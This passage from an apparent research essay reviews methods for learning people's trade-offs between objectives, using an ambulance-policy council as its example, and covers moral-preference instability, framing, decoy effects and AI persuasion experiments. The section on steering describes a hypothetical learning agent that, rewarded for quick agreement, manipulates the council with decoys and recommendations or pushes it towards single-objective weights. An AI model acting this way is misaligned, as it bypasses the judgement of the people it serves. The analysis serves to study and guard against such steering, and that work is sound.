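multiplied by a constant. If that constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, five objectives would need about 28 comparisons at $\epsilon = 0.1$. That is far less work than reading hundreds of options.

The guarantee on quality is weaker. In one version of the method, it limits the shortfall from the person's best policy to a constant times $k^{13/6}\epsilon^{1/3}$. To halve that limit, the person would have to notice differences one eighth as large.

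The questions are also strange, because doing nothing, for an ambulance service, means sending no ambulances. The council would have to say whether it prefers A to a service that runs C on 78% of days and ignores every call on the rest. Councillors who judge each day separately would reject the mixture whatever the percentage. A single wrong answer can also skew the result permanently. If the council had wrongly chosen the mixture in the first row, the search would never have gone above 0.5 and would have put the weight on lives at 0.24 or less. Like any method that ends with a weighted sum, this one can never recommend B. The later *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) also leaves preferences that are not weighted sums to future work.

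Shao and colleagues display a policy as at most $k+1$ possible courses of events, each with a probability, whose average matches the policy's scores exactly. In their example, a commuter compares a road that takes 40 minutes nine times in ten, and three hours otherwise, with a subway journey that always takes an hour. The council would see at most three sample nights for each policy. A random sample of nights could leave out a rare disaster, but these nights must reflect its effect on the scores because their average has to match the policy's.

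### Shortening the list

Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, sort policies into groups so that people can look at a few groups instead of every policy. Policies with similar scores can behave differently, as the Belgian lockdown policies did, so the program looks for groups whose members are alike in both scores and behaviour. To compare behaviour, it runs each policy 50 times and picks out the five situations in which the choice of action mattered most, measured by the gap between the expected scores of the best and worst actions.

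In a highway simulation, the agent had to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. Training produced 12 policies, and grouping them by score gave very different groups from grouping them by behaviour. Three fast policies had similar scores, but two overtook flexibly while the third always kept far behind the car in front and overtook cautiously, which Osika and colleagues note can be dangerous on a real road. They suggest showing non-technical decision-makers one representative policy from each group. Their comparisons with a standard grouping method measured how cohesive the groups were, not whether people choose better from representatives. Whoever picks the representatives can also steer the choice.

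Another way to shorten the list is to keep only policies that some accepted idea of fairness would recommend. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use a family of formulas that combine what $N$ groups of people receive, $x_1$ to $x_N$, into one number:

$$f(\mathbf{x}, p) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity it becomes the worst-off group's result. People who disagree about fairness can therefore disagree about $p$. The algorithm produces a portfolio, a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every $p$ in this range. The limit on the portfolio's size depends on how close to optimal the policies must be and on the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards, but not on the number of groups.

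Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi service, on aid after a natural disaster and on an Indian health programme for mothers that has to decide who gets a call from a health worker. No portfolio needed more than 10 policies. In the health programme, a single policy achieved at least 92% of the best possible result for every $p$, and two achieved 98%. The computer does the extra work, taking 69 rounds of optimisation to find a portfolio of seven health policies. A faster version found seven that were almost as good in seven rounds.

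The ambulance example shows what a portfolio can leave out. Suppose again that people in the centre give lives a weight of 0.8 and people in the outskirts give them 0.2.

| Policy | Average ($p = 1$) | Nash welfare ($p = 0$) | Worst-off group ($p = -\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 5.08 | 3.4 |
| B | 5.0 | 5.00 | 5.0 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.08 | 3.4 |

B gets at least 91% of the best result for every $p$, and either A or B always achieves the best result. A portfolio could therefore drop C, the policy that people in the outskirts like most. The formulas treat all groups alike, so they give A and C the same value even though the two policies favour opposite halves of the city. A portfolio is a reasonable starting list for a council, but someone should check whether it omits options that a whole district would have wanted.

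People can also narrow the list themselves. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for cases such as planning internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer, where clinicians may have to choose a plan while the patient is under anaesthesia. The clinician sets a target and a strict limit for each objective, for example that radiation should reach more than 95% of the tumour and must reach at least 90%. The tool shows a few plans, the clinician changes one target or limit, and it shows a few more. It also looks for good plans just outside the limits, in case the clinician has ruled out something better. That check would help a council that had excluded policy A by demanding a cover score of at least 4. Chen and colleagues tried the tool on three real patient cases, and in a separate study, people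 choosing pictures for magazine covers decided more efficiently and with more confidence.

*Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) requires even less of the user in each round. The user picks a favourite policy, and the agent searches only for policies that improve on it. The test used an artificial user, so it shows that the search narrows as intended, but not how tiring the process is for people.

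### Help with keeping track

Even a short list can be hard to handle if each option has many parts. In Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), *From Overload to Convergence*, 32 people played tenants negotiating a lease with an AI landlord built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each did four negotiations unaided, over one, three, five and seven issues, and then four more with a visual display. Every issue, such as which bills the rent covered, had seven possible outcomes, and a private table showed the tenants how many points each outcome was worth to them. The display shaded the outcomes that suited the tenant and that the landlord seemed likely to accept, and a bar showed how close the two sides were.

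Without the display, tenants' results, as a share of the best possible, stayed steady with up to three issues, then fell sharply at five and again at seven. With it, they did not decline significantly. Agreements made with the display were on average 12.4 points closer to the Pareto front at seven issues, but the difference was only 0.09 at one issue. Participants using it also reported less mental demand and more confidence.

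Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone used the display second. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the display made conversations shorter or longer. More importantly, the tenants already knew what every outcome was worth to them, unlike people facing a moral choice. They struggled to remember earlier offers and guess what the landlord wanted, and the display could do much of that for them. A council's computer can list the scores, but the council has no table showing what a point of cover is worth. The limit of three issues is therefore evidence about how many issues people can track in a negotiation, and a council may be able to weigh a different number of objectives.

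Showing less at a time has a drawback too, since it can mean asking more questions. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) studies how to find a person's favourite item in a large database. In its experiments, displaying more attributes per question reduced the number of questions needed but made each one more demanding, and the researchers settled on a maximum of seven attributes. Drago and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Their four-way comparison takes little effort to answer, but each answer gives the system less information than more detailed feedback would. When a method needs few questions, each one may simply be harder.

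### Effort worth keeping

Reading through dominated policies, or trying to remember which of 75 settings had the shortest queues, does not help councillors weigh lives against cover. Finding out what poor cover is like for people in the outskirts, and asking why colleagues rank the policies differently, are part of making the decision. One way to tell whether a step matters is to ask whether a councillor who skipped it could still explain the choice to the family of a patient who died.

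Studies of people's reactions support the distinction. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues confirmed that people do not want to put in effort that seems unnecessary, but their participants found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences were linked to the outcomes. In the Munich study, most participants agreed that the methods had helped them become aware of their preferences, and they tended to prefer answering the questions calmly at home to answering them in a 15-minute appointment. If answering helps people form a view, a system that predicts their answers to spare them the questions may also take away a chance to form one, even though ranking methods by the number of queries favors such a system.

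Deliberation also takes less effort than it seems to when people choose a policy and leave the individual decisions to the agent. Suppose 15 councillors each spend six hours on the choice, for a total of 90 hours. An agent that reconsiders 20 vehicles every five minutes makes about 2.1 million decisions in a year, so the council's time averages roughly a seventh of a second per decision. A dispatcher who has to answer dilemmas during a shift cannot spread the effort this way, so removing needless work matters most for dispatchers.

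For residents, the effort also affects who takes part. More than half of those who started the Munich questionnaire did not finish it, and the figures do not show why. Those who completed a long consultation on ambulances would probably be mostly people with time to spare. The service could pay residents for their time, as Parmar and Silpasuwanchai did when they gave participants the equivalent of $10, plus a bonus of up to $30 for good results. It could not copy the bonus, because there is no agreed way to score how much a resident ought to care about cover.

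## Whether people's moral answers are consistent enough to use

A council could answer 28 comparisons in a few minutes, but its answers are useful only if it would give much the same ones next week. Most methods for learning preferences assume that it would. They model each person as answering from a fixed utility function, with some random error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls such models noisily rational, and the Bradley-Terry formula is one of them.

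Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors have patterns. For example, people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, in which case there may be no ready-made utility function to consult.

### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Their larger study described each patient by years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered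 so that people would be less likely to notice. Of 82 recruits, 52 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

Nearly everybody agreed on three of the six pairs, and individuals gave their own usual answer to these more than 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided the participants, and individuals gave their usual answer to those only 86% to 88% of the time. In one of the divisive pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

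The lowest possible score is 50%, which someone gets by giving each answer half the time, so 86% is less consistent than it sounds. If a councillor gives their usual answer 86% of the time, any two of their answers to that question conflict with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24. A method that asks each question only once cannot detect these conflicts.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the instability. Participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the pair just described, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds otherwise. Instability was most closely associated with how close the two patients were in priority, based on weights Boerstler and colleagues inferred from each person's other answers. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this association.

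Another result fits the model less well. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate program on each person's answers from each session and compared the programs' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Programs trained on two sessions of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, against 73.4% for programs trained on different people. For an artificial respondent with a fixed rule, agreement was only 88.6%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. The figure for the same person was therefore a little closer to the figure for different people than to the figure for a fixed rule.

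*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Both the answers and the rules inferred from them were steady for 147 people, and both were unsteady for 153. Programs that learned individual preferences mispredicted the unsteady group's choices more often, by 16 percentage points for one common method.

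People in the kidney studies departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on divisive pairs, which is a higher rate than researchers have tested their systems against. When Peschl and colleagues replaced a tenth of the answers to MORAL with random ones, the error rose sharply. About half of those random answers would have matched the originals by chance, so the test reversed only about 5% of answers. Both kidney studies used members of the public with nothing at stake, however, and a transplant committee or an ambulance council might answer more consistently.

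### How people reason about such cases

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews that asked 20 people to explain their choices about kidney allocation aloud. Four changed their opinion about whether some feature mattered while giving reasons. One had said that a patient's capacity to work should be irrelevant, then used it as a sign of quality of life. Six others were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients.

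The interviews also show why weights can misrepresent a person whose moral reasoning is consistent. Half the participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed the features. One counted only whether a patient had any dependents, because losing a parent seemed an enormous harm whether it happened to one child or two. Others counted only young dependents. Many participants said assigning weights came closest to what they were doing, but they could say only which features mattered more, not give exact numbers. A program that fits weights to their answers would treat some of this reasoning as error.

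### Preferences made in the asking

Psychologists had found reasons to doubt that people have a stored utility function decades earlier. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with about the same average value. One bet might give a 99% chance of $4 and the other a 33% chance of $16, with small losses otherwise. The students first chose a bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

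Random error can't produce this pattern, because it should have made the opposite contradiction, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, roughly as common. That contradiction made up 3% of responses, against 42.5% for the predicted one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people start from the prize when they set a price and adjust downwards too little, whereas a direct choice draws attention to the odds. They later found the same reversals among casino patrons (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reanalysed a recent experiment and found that in 80% of comparisons people still favoured the safe option more when choosing than when valuing.

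An ambulance council could therefore choose C over A but, when asked how many points of cover one point on lives is worth, give a figure that implies A is better. This could happen even if neither answer is a mistake.

People also give answers when they have no preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which somebody had given clearly different ratings to identical text, they judged 25 to reflect no real opinion and 14 to reflect opinions formed on the spot. The split is only indicative because it depends on their reading of the content, but value-laden material mostly fell into the group with opinions formed on the spot. A choice between lives and cover probably would too.

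### Preferences that go in circles

Preferences are transitive if somebody who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Any utility function implies this, because it ranks options by the numbers it assigns them. Tversky (1969) reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that, under certain conditions, people predictably violate transitivity when they choose among gambles.

A person can rank the attributes and ignore small differences on the most important one. A participant in the kidney interviews described doing this, putting years of life first and counting dependents only if the years were close. Similarly, a councillor might pick the ambulance policy that saves more lives if the scores for lives saved differ by more than 4 points, and otherwise pick the one with better cover.

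- Between A (9, 2) and B (5, 5), lives differ by 4, so cover decides and B wins.
- Between B (5, 5) and C (2, 9), lives differ by 3, so cover decides and C wins.
- Between A and C, lives differ by 7, so A wins.

The councillor prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If two policies are compared first and the winner is then compared with the third, the third always wins. The councillor would give the same answers every time, so repeating the questions would not reveal the inconsistency. The Bradley-Terry model fits these answers best with a weight of 0.5 on lives, the same weight as for somebody who values the two objectives equally.

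How often people reason like this is disputed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking. According to Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Tversky's finding stayed controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order. People whose preferences vary from day to day can also appear to have circular preferences, even if their preferences are transitive at every moment. For moral questions, changing preferences are a better-documented problem than circular ones.

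### Two opposite answers

The council's first answer, C over A, raised the belief in a weight of 0.2 on lives from 0.5 to 0.985. Suppose the service repeats the question a week later and the council picks A. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.985 \times 0.015}{0.985 \times 0.015 + 0.015 \times 0.985} = 0.5$$

The two answers cancel and leave the belief where it started because the system considered only two weights. If it also considers a weight of 0.5, with all three equally likely at first, the answers no longer cancel.

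| Weight on lives | Belief at the start | After choosing C | After then choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The system now assigns a 90% probability to the council valuing lives and cover equally. That would be right if the council were indifferent. But somebody may have pressed the wrong button, or the council may have changed its mind between the two questions. It may have found the choice hard in Chang's sense and been torn both times. Or it may have wanted B, which neither question offered, and picked differently each time between two policies it disliked. No weights can represent a preference for B, and at a weight of 0.5 the agent would rank B last of the three.

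### What the methods do about it

The simplest remedy is to have the model allow for more noise in people's answers. If it assumes that one answer in ten is random, the council's first answer raises the belief in 0.2 to 0.94 instead of 0.985, and a single mistaken answer affects the result less.

Repeating a question can show how much noise to expect in the answers. If the council chose C over A in 86% of repeats, the gap between them under the Bradley-Terry model would be about 1.8 points, whereas the weight of 0.2 implies 4.2. But a strong preference reported unreliably produces the same percentage as a weak preference reported reliably, so repeating one question cannot show which one the council has.

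*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* proves how many comparisons are enough when answers contain random error. With $d$ objectives, a permitted error of $\epsilon$ and a probability $\delta$ of missing it, the number grows no faster than a constant times

$$\frac{d \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The paper also proves that no method can always succeed with fewer than roughly $d/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, so halving the error takes about four times as many. With five objectives, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,500 comparisons if the constant is 1. Shao and colleagues' formula gave about 28, because they assumed that people answer correctly whenever they can tell two policies apart. The two formulas define $\epsilon$ differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how many more comparisons ordinary human error could require. The proof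 assumes that one fixed set of weights lies behind every answer, so it covers slips but offers no guarantee for a council that changes its mind, wants B or has circular preferences.

People's mistakes also tend to fall on difficult comparisons rather than at random. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these comparisons reveal the most about where a person's preference switches, but they are also the ones on which people waver. This affects interactive systems because, as they learn, their later questions tend to be close calls for the person answering. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately reversed 30% of the comparisons used to train programs that score chatbot answers. The smaller program reversed 23% of its preferences when the reversed comparisons were the clearest ones, and 40% when they were the closest calls.

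A system could discard contradictory answers, or drop people who often contradict themselves, but either risks changing the result. In one set of ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher out of 100. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If residents who waver tend to favour cover, dropping them would move the ambulance service towards A, and an engineer cleaning the data would have made that choice.

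Other methods allow revision by giving recent answers more weight. If only two weights are possible and the first answer counts half as much as the second, the probability the agent gives to a weight of 0.2 falls to 0.11 after the council switches to A. This suits a council that has changed its mind, but if the second answer was a mistake, the agent now follows the mistaken answer.

Some systems let people decline to choose. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a teacher can give a comparison a middle label, which stands for both "equally good" and "ambiguous". The label therefore doesn't distinguish indifference from a hard choice, whereas Drago and colleagues' four answers do.

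### Error or moral learning

On one reading, people's answers lose their authority if they are inconsistent. The council was asked so that its judgement would settle the trade-off, and it can't do that if its judgement depends on the day or the type of question. Boerstler and colleagues accept that people may waver between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, but argue that a passing mood should not decide which patient gets a kidney.

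The changes may instead show people working out what they think. The interviews support this, since some participants changed their view while giving reasons. Research cited in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) found that choosing changes preferences mostly when they start out weak or uncertain, as a council's would if it were comparing lives with cover for the first time. A system that held the council to its first answers would enforce the ones the council had thought about least. In the survey by Keswani and colleagues, the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had decided what mattered. This looks like learning, but fatigue would produce the same trend, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that the two cannot be distinguished from a record of choices alone.

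Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 11 participants that their prices and choices conflicted, to see how they would respond. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the interviewer described a money pump, a series of trades that exploits the contradiction, and two refused to change. In a transcript of one interview, a student had priced the riskier bet at 550 points and the safer one at 400, but preferred to play the safer one. The interviewer sold the student the riskier bet for 550, swapped it for the safer one and bought that back for 401, leaving the student with neither bet and 149 points down. The student conceded the point, but still felt that a lower price would be untrue and that the safer bet was the better one to play.

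These interviews show that some contradictions remain after a full explanation. They are weaker evidence about learning, because the interviewer pushed hard and nobody checked whether the new answers lasted. A councillor's fluent explanation is also weak evidence of a settled view. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot responses and sometimes showed them the rejected one as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some defended the response they had turned down. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people noticed a third to a half of such swaps at the time.

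A better test would show the councillor both answers without pressing for either, record which one they stand by and why, and ask again some weeks later. It should also include new pairs of policies, to see whether the reason they gave predicts their choices.

| What lay behind the two answers | What to expect on asking further |
|---|---|
| A slip | The councillor recognises one answer as a mistake, and later answers match the other |
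| A change of mind | The new answer lasts, and the stated reason predicts choices between new policies |
| A hard choice | The councillor stays torn, even after a small improvement to A |
| A wish for B | The councillor picks B once it is on offer |

The kidney surveys could not include this test because they disguised the repeated questions. The test would have suited the two Amsterdam traffic experts, who reached different settings when they compared pairs.

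How consistent councillors need to be also depends on the size of the majority. Suppose each of 15 councillors gives their usual answer 86% of the time. If 12 of them usually prefer C to A, a single vote would go to A only about 1% of the time. If 8 usually prefer C and 7 prefer A, it would go to A 39% of the time, and the council would do better to discuss the question and vote again than to treat a narrow result as its settled view. Both figures assume that councillors err independently, so a large majority would offer no protection if the way staff put the question pushed everyone in the same direction.

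## How the presentation of options can steer the choice

If staff present a question in a way that pushes every councillor towards the same policy, the vote will look decisive, and asking again in the same words won't reveal the problem. This can happen even if everything staff say is true. Someone has to decide what to call each objective, how to measure it, which policies to show and in what order, whether to recommend one, and what to ask next, and any of these decisions can change the answer.

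### Names, units and defaults

Suppose the ambulance service splits "lives saved" into two columns, one for cardiac arrests and one for serious injuries, and A leads on both. A now leads on two objectives out of three instead of one out of two, although the service itself has not changed. A councillor who counts columns will therefore lean towards A.

The choice of units can also affect which option looks better. Suppose the service answers 2,000 life-threatening calls a year, a point on lives stands for four survivors, and a point on cover takes a minute off the average wait in the worst-served district. Moving from A to B then means 16 more deaths a year, which lowers the survival rate by 0.8 percentage points, and shortens the wait by a fifth, from 15 minutes to 12. All four figures are correct, but a slide that compares "16 more deaths" with "3 minutes" favours A, while one that compares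 "0.8 points" with "a fifth" favours B.

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that wording can strongly affect a choice about lives. They asked participants to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the programmes were described by the number of people saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a gamble that would save 200 on average. When they were described by the number of deaths, only 22% preferred the certain option. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with thousands of people and found the effect again, at about half the original size. Both experiments offered a choice between a certainty and a gamble, so they don't show how much wording would affect a council's choice between lives and cover.

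A default is the option that takes effect if nobody acts. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. With no default, 79% agreed. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues analysed 58 default experiments in 2019 and found that defaults had a substantial effect on average, but that the effect varied a great deal between studies. The ambulance service's default is usually the policy it already runs. A recommendation on the screen may influence people's choices in a similar way, and the weight that analysts highlighted for the lung committee may have done so.

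The order of presentation can also affect the choice. According to *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021), people in a wide range of fields tend to give more weight to evidence near the start of a sequence. When the system asks people to compare options, the order of the questions can even determine the result. If a councillor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whoever schedules the comparisons could pick the winner.

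### How policy D can win votes for B

B beats policy D on both objectives, while A and C each beat it on only one. Hardly anyone would choose D, but listing it can draw people towards B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and call D a decoy.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) explains the effect through ranks. In a simple version, a councillor scores each policy on each objective by the number of other policies it beats, then weights lives at 55% and cover at 45%. With A, B and C on the list, A gets 1.1 points, B gets 1.0 and C gets 0.9. Adding D changes the scores to 1.65 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.35 for C, so the choice switches from A to B. The Borda count produced the same reversal among residents' models, but here it happens in one person's judgement.

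*The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2017) measured the effect with 305 people recruited online. Participants chose between a cleaner gym and one with more varied machines. Some also saw a third gym, the decoy, which was slightly worse than one of the two. Half the groups saw the scores in a table and half on a scatterplot, which plots each option as a point. The figures below give the change in the share of people who chose the gym that the decoy resembled.

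| Display | Decoy resembles the gym with more variety | Decoy resembles the cleaner gym |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +20 points | −6 points |
| Scatterplot | +3 points | +18 points |

Each group had only about 50 people, so the differences between the four cells may be mostly chance, but taken together the results favour a real effect in both displays. In the tables, the effect was about half the size found in the earlier experiment the researchers were replicating.

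In a second experiment, 73 people chose lottery tickets from scatterplots with about 20 points. One of the two best tickets received 83% of choices when the dominated points lay near it, and 67% when they lay near the other. Some psychologists had expected the effect to disappear with so many options. Aviz's page of supporting materials, *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, lists three experiments and reports good evidence only from the first and third, which are the two in the paper. The published results may therefore look somewhat stronger than the team's full set of results.

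Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Frederick and colleagues found that a decoy nearly doubled an option's share when gambles appeared as numbers in a table, but had no effect when wheels like pie charts showed the odds. Other researchers have questioned the methods that Frederick's group and others used in experiments that failed to find the effect. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) describes the effect as large when people see numbers or graphs of numbers, and says it is unclear why it arises only in some domains. The evidence is strongest for formats like the table or chart of policy scores a council might read, although choosing a gym or a lottery ticket is very different from making a moral choice.

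Familiarity with the subject and strong prior preferences weaken the effect, which should help councillors who know their districts. But people who expect to justify their choice show a stronger effect, and councillors have to defend their votes in public. Dimara and colleagues note that this may be because people can justify an option by pointing out that it is better than the decoy. For example, a councillor torn between A and B can at least say that B is better than D.

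### Why there is no neutral menu

One remedy is to take D off the list. Dimara, Bailly and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, tested two remedies using lottery tickets shown on scatterplots. In an experiment with 207 people, outlining the points on the Pareto front weakened the effect but did not remove it. In another, with 203 people, letting participants delete dominated points from the chart strongly reduced the effect.

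They did not recommend hiding every dominated option, because that assumes the computer has all of the user's criteria. D may be worth keeping, for instance, if the council cares about crews' knowledge of the districts and nobody has made it an objective. Inferior options can also show what the available policies are generally like. If councillors can delete D themselves, they decide whether it is worth keeping.

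With D gone, the council sees A, B and C, and B is in the middle. The compromise effect is people's tendency to avoid extremes and choose a middle option. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic did not add more undominated options to their experiment, partly because this effect would have interfered with the one they were measuring. The service could remove B's advantage by showing only A and C, but then the council could not choose B.

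Showing a different set of policies can also change which one is in the middle. Suppose the agent has found another policy, E, that keeps every vehicle in the centre and scores (9.8, 0.5). If the council sees E, A and B, then A becomes the compromise, even though its scores haven't changed and all three policies are on the Pareto front.

Showing the whole Pareto front can still steer the choice, because someone has to group or shorten a list of hundreds of options, and a chart needs an initial view. A random sample depends on which options the algorithm happened to find. If it found forty slight variations on option A and two on option B, a sample of five would usually contain no version of B.

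A service therefore cannot claim that its menu of options had no influence, but it can say who chose the menu and why, and check whether the council makes the same decision from a different one. A council that picks B from {A, B, C}, from {A, B, C, D} and from {E, A, B} probably wants B. If it switches to A when E is added, its preference is weak and it should discuss the choice further.

When staff are unsure whether to list a serious option, adding it is usually the smaller risk. Listing D may push councillors towards B, but they can resist that influence, whereas they cannot choose B if the list leaves it out, however carefully they weigh A and C.

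### Steering by accident and steering for gain

An engineer who forgets to filter out D steers the council by accident. Over many decisions, such mistakes would probably favour different policies at different times. A vendor who earns more when vehicles travel further has a reason to leave in options like D whenever they favour policies that increase travel.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. A decoy chosen to win votes for B is close to manipulation even though every score on the screen is true, because it works without giving the council a reason to think B is better than A.

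A learning agent could acquire the same habit without anyone planning it. Suppose developers want to save the council time, so they give the agent a reward of 1 when the council accepts a policy and subtract 0.1 for each question. A balanced display leads to agreement after five questions on average, so it earns 0.5. A display that puts D next to B and marks B as recommended takes two questions and earns 0.8. An agent that learns by trial and error which display to use will move towards the second, even though its reward doesn't depend on which policy the council accepts.

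Rewarding the agent for approval instead might not help. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic cite brain-imaging studies in which a decoy reduced the negative emotions that come with a decision. Councillors may therefore rate the tool higher when a decoy has made their choice feel easier.

Developers create another incentive if they reward the agent by how well the chosen policy scores under the weights it has inferred. The best available score is 5.5 when the weight on lives is 0.5, but A scores 9 when that weight is 1. The agent would therefore gain from questions that lead the council to care about only one objective, because a council torn between the two would earn it the least reward.

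The interactive methods that Peschl and colleagues and Li and Guo proposed do not create this incentive, because they choose questions by how much the answers should reveal about the user's preferences. They can still steer people by accident. The incentive would arise if developers trained the part that chooses questions on user ratings or time to agreement, which are easy to measure. Some proposals would also give software more chances to influence people. The survey by Osika and colleagues suggests guiding decision-makers towards interesting solutions and adapting tools to each person's decision-making style. It lists how explanations affect the decision, for better or worse, as an open question.

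### What experiments on AI persuasion add

A tool that talks with the council could steer its choice through conversation as well as through how it arranges the options. The best evidence on how far conversation can move people comes from studies of political views and charitable giving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, AI systems moved views on UK policies 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

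AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which were false. A tool that gives the council twelve facts in favour of B and three in favour of A might therefore steer it towards B, even if all fifteen are true.

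The AI's effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading is less reassuring for a council, which may vote on the day of the conversation and then run the policy for years. In the experiment on giving, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

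Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the persuasive effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world.

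Neither figure transfers directly to decision support. Councillors who use a tool to choose an ambulance policy will discuss it at length, as in the open conversation, so the topic does not have to come up by chance. But they expect information and may not be on guard against an argument. They also hear other things from colleagues, officials and residents, unlike participants in a one-to-one experiment.

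People may also be less inclined to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince it.

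Councillors' satisfaction ratings would be a poor way for a service to detect that its decision tool was misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The systems could move belief substantially in either direction, and participants rated those promoting a conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than those debunking it.

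### Safeguards

Some safeguards have experimental support, though mostly from choices unlike a council's.

| Safeguard | What happened | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining the Pareto front | Weakened the attraction effect | Dimara and colleagues (2018) |
| Letting people delete dominated options | Reduced the effect strongly | Dimara and colleagues (2018) |
| Telling the AI to give only accurate information | Sharply cut its power to promote conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues |
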